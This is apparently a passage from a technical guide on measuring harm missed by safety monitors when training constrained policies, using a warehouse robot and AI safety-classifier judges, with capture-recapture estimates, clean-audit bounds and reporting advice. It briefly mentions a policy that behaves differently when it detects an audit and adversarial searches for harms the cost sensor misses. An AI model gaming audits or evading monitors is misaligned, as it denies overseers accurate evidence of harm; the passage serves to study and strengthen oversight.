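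More capable judges also missed most of the harmful responses that Jev missed. Jev confidently passed 10 responses that the auditors marked as harmful. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge during training, caught none of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and no others. Ten cases are too few to estimate a precise detection rate, and they come from one policy family.

Shared errors also appear in work that isn't about safety. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three language models to grade 84 items on which Jev had made some of its most confident errors in grading against written criteria. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected from how often they usually give those answers.

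Agreement among similar judges is weak evidence that a policy is safe, so a reference sensor should work on a different principle from the training sensor. For the warehouse robot, an inspector who looks for scraped paint is a better check on a camera classifier than a second classifier run on the same footage.

### Estimating what both sensors missed

If two sensors fail independently, the overlap between the harms they detect can be used to estimate how much harm both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals.

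Suppose an overhead camera supplies the robot's recorded cost and finds 60 contacts in 300 episodes. Microphones kept out of training find 50, and 30 contacts appear in both lists. The calculation is:

1. The camera found 30 of the microphones' 50 contacts, or 60%.
2. If it finds 60% of all contacts, its 60 contacts imply a total of 60/0.6 = 100.
3. The two lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different contacts, so both sensors missed about 20.

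The estimated total is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap. Chapman's correction for small samples gives an estimate of 99, with a simple 95% range of about 84 to 115.

The estimate is too low when the sensors' detections are positively correlated. Suppose the 100 contacts all happened in aisles with both sensors, and another 50 happened in an aisle with neither. The true total is 150, including 70 that neither sensor detected. But the counts are still 60, 50 and 30, so the estimate stays at 100 however many contacts happen in the uncovered aisle.

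The two safety classifiers show how large the method's error can be. If we count every harmful response that a classifier didn't confidently miss as found, Jev found 237 and Llama-Guard-3 found 238, with 223 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 253, which implies that both classifiers missed about 1 response, when in fact both missed 15.

Negative correlation instead makes the estimated total too high. Front and rear bumpers rarely record the same contact, so their overlap is close to zero and the estimate becomes very large, even if together they miss nothing.

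The counts from two sensors can't reveal whether their errors are correlated. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease registers, notes that checking for dependence requires at least one more source and recommends using three or more. A designer with only two can report a range. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) expresses the dependence as an odds ratio, which is 1 when the sources are independent:

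missed by both = odds ratio × (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

The camera and microphones missed 30 × 20/30 = 20 contacts if the odds ratio is 1, and 80 if it is 4. A designer who thinks the odds ratio lies between 1 and 4 should therefore report a total of between 100 and 160 contacts. The odds ratio for the two safety classifiers was about 16.

Taking the second source as a simple random sample, without regard to the first, avoids the problem because it makes the two sources independent by design. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) show this in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. They used the method to count breast-cancer recurrences in Atlanta, with routine reports as the first source and a review of the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients as the second.

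For the robot, an inspector could examine the shelves after 60 of the 300 episodes, chosen at random. Suppose the inspector finds 30 contacts, 18 of which the camera missed. Since the sample covers 20% of episodes, the estimated number of missed contacts across all episodes is 18/0.2 = 90. Adding the 60 contacts the camera recorded over all 300 episodes gives an estimated total of 150, which includes contacts in the uncovered aisle. The standard formula gives a 95% range of about 113 to 187 for this total, and the range would be wider if contacts cluster in a few episodes.

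Spot checks can supply this same correction during training, but here it only tests the finished policy. Much the same conditions apply. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) requires that neither source influence who or what enters the other, and that the sample identify cases without error.

### The limit from a clean audit

An audit may find no harm at all. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random episodes of the final policy and every one is clean. If the true share of harmful episodes is h, the chance of this result is (1 − h)³⁰⁰. Setting the chance to 5% gives:

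h = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the usual shortcut for cases where no harm has been found. After n clean cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is 3/n. If 300 episodes are all clean, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of episodes are harmful. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean episodes.

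A limit of 1% still allows 10 harmful episodes a day in a warehouse that runs 1,000. It also doesn't measure how severe they are. If one episode can do at most 50 units of harm, average harm could be as high as 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units per episode, which may exceed the budget.

If the sample isn't random, the limit applies only to the kind of episode the auditor sampled. Suppose all 300 episodes come from the day shift and a third of the robot's work happens at night. The night episodes could all be harmful, so the limit for the whole operation is about 34%. A policy that behaves differently when it detects an audit creates the same problem.

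The guide also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection was. If the auditor notices harm in only half of the harmful episodes, the limit doubles to 2%, and at a detection rate of 10% it rises to 10%. If the auditor watches footage from the training camera and the harm happens out of its view, the detection rate is zero and the audit sets no limit on that harm, however many episodes it covers. The designer can estimate the auditor's detection rate by staging some contacts and mixing them into the sample.

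The designer should choose the final policy before the audit. Suppose ten versions of a policy each cause harm in 1% of episodes. Each has about a 5% chance of a clean audit, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reporting only a version that passed would make it look safer than the evidence supports. Further training also requires a new audit, since it can move the policy towards harm the auditor hasn't sampled.

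A deliberate search is better at finding rare failures than a random sample. People, or another program, try to make the policy cause harm that the cost sensor misses. They can test the aisles without cameras and the movements that training made more common. One success proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens, because the searchers chose the conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that an unsuccessful search doesn't imply low risk, especially when the searchers have limited access or resources.

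### What to report about a constrained policy

*No Free Checker* proposes nine figures for anyone who publishes results from a verifier, including the number of independent trials, false positives and false negatives separately, and the verifier's errors before and after training. A report on a constrained policy can be shorter, but it should give the number of episodes behind each figure and name the version of the policy it describes. It should state:

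- Task progress, because a policy can achieve a low cost by doing very little. The survey notes that benchmarks which score safety separately from success agree that policies that complete more tasks aren't safer. For the robot, the entry might be 2,500 deliveries in 300 episodes.
- Recorded cost and its budget. The camera recorded 60 contacts, or 0.2 per episode, against a budget of 0.2.
- Reference cost, with its range and the way the designer chose the sample. The random inspections imply 0.5 contacts per episode, with a range of about 0.38 to 0.62.
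- The detection rate on the final policy, for each type of action where there are enough cases. The camera recorded 12 of the 30 contacts that the inspector found, or 40%, with a 95% range of about 25% to 58%.
- Harms that nobody measured, and any blind spot that the reference sensor may share. For the robot, these include floor wear and contact too light to leave a mark.
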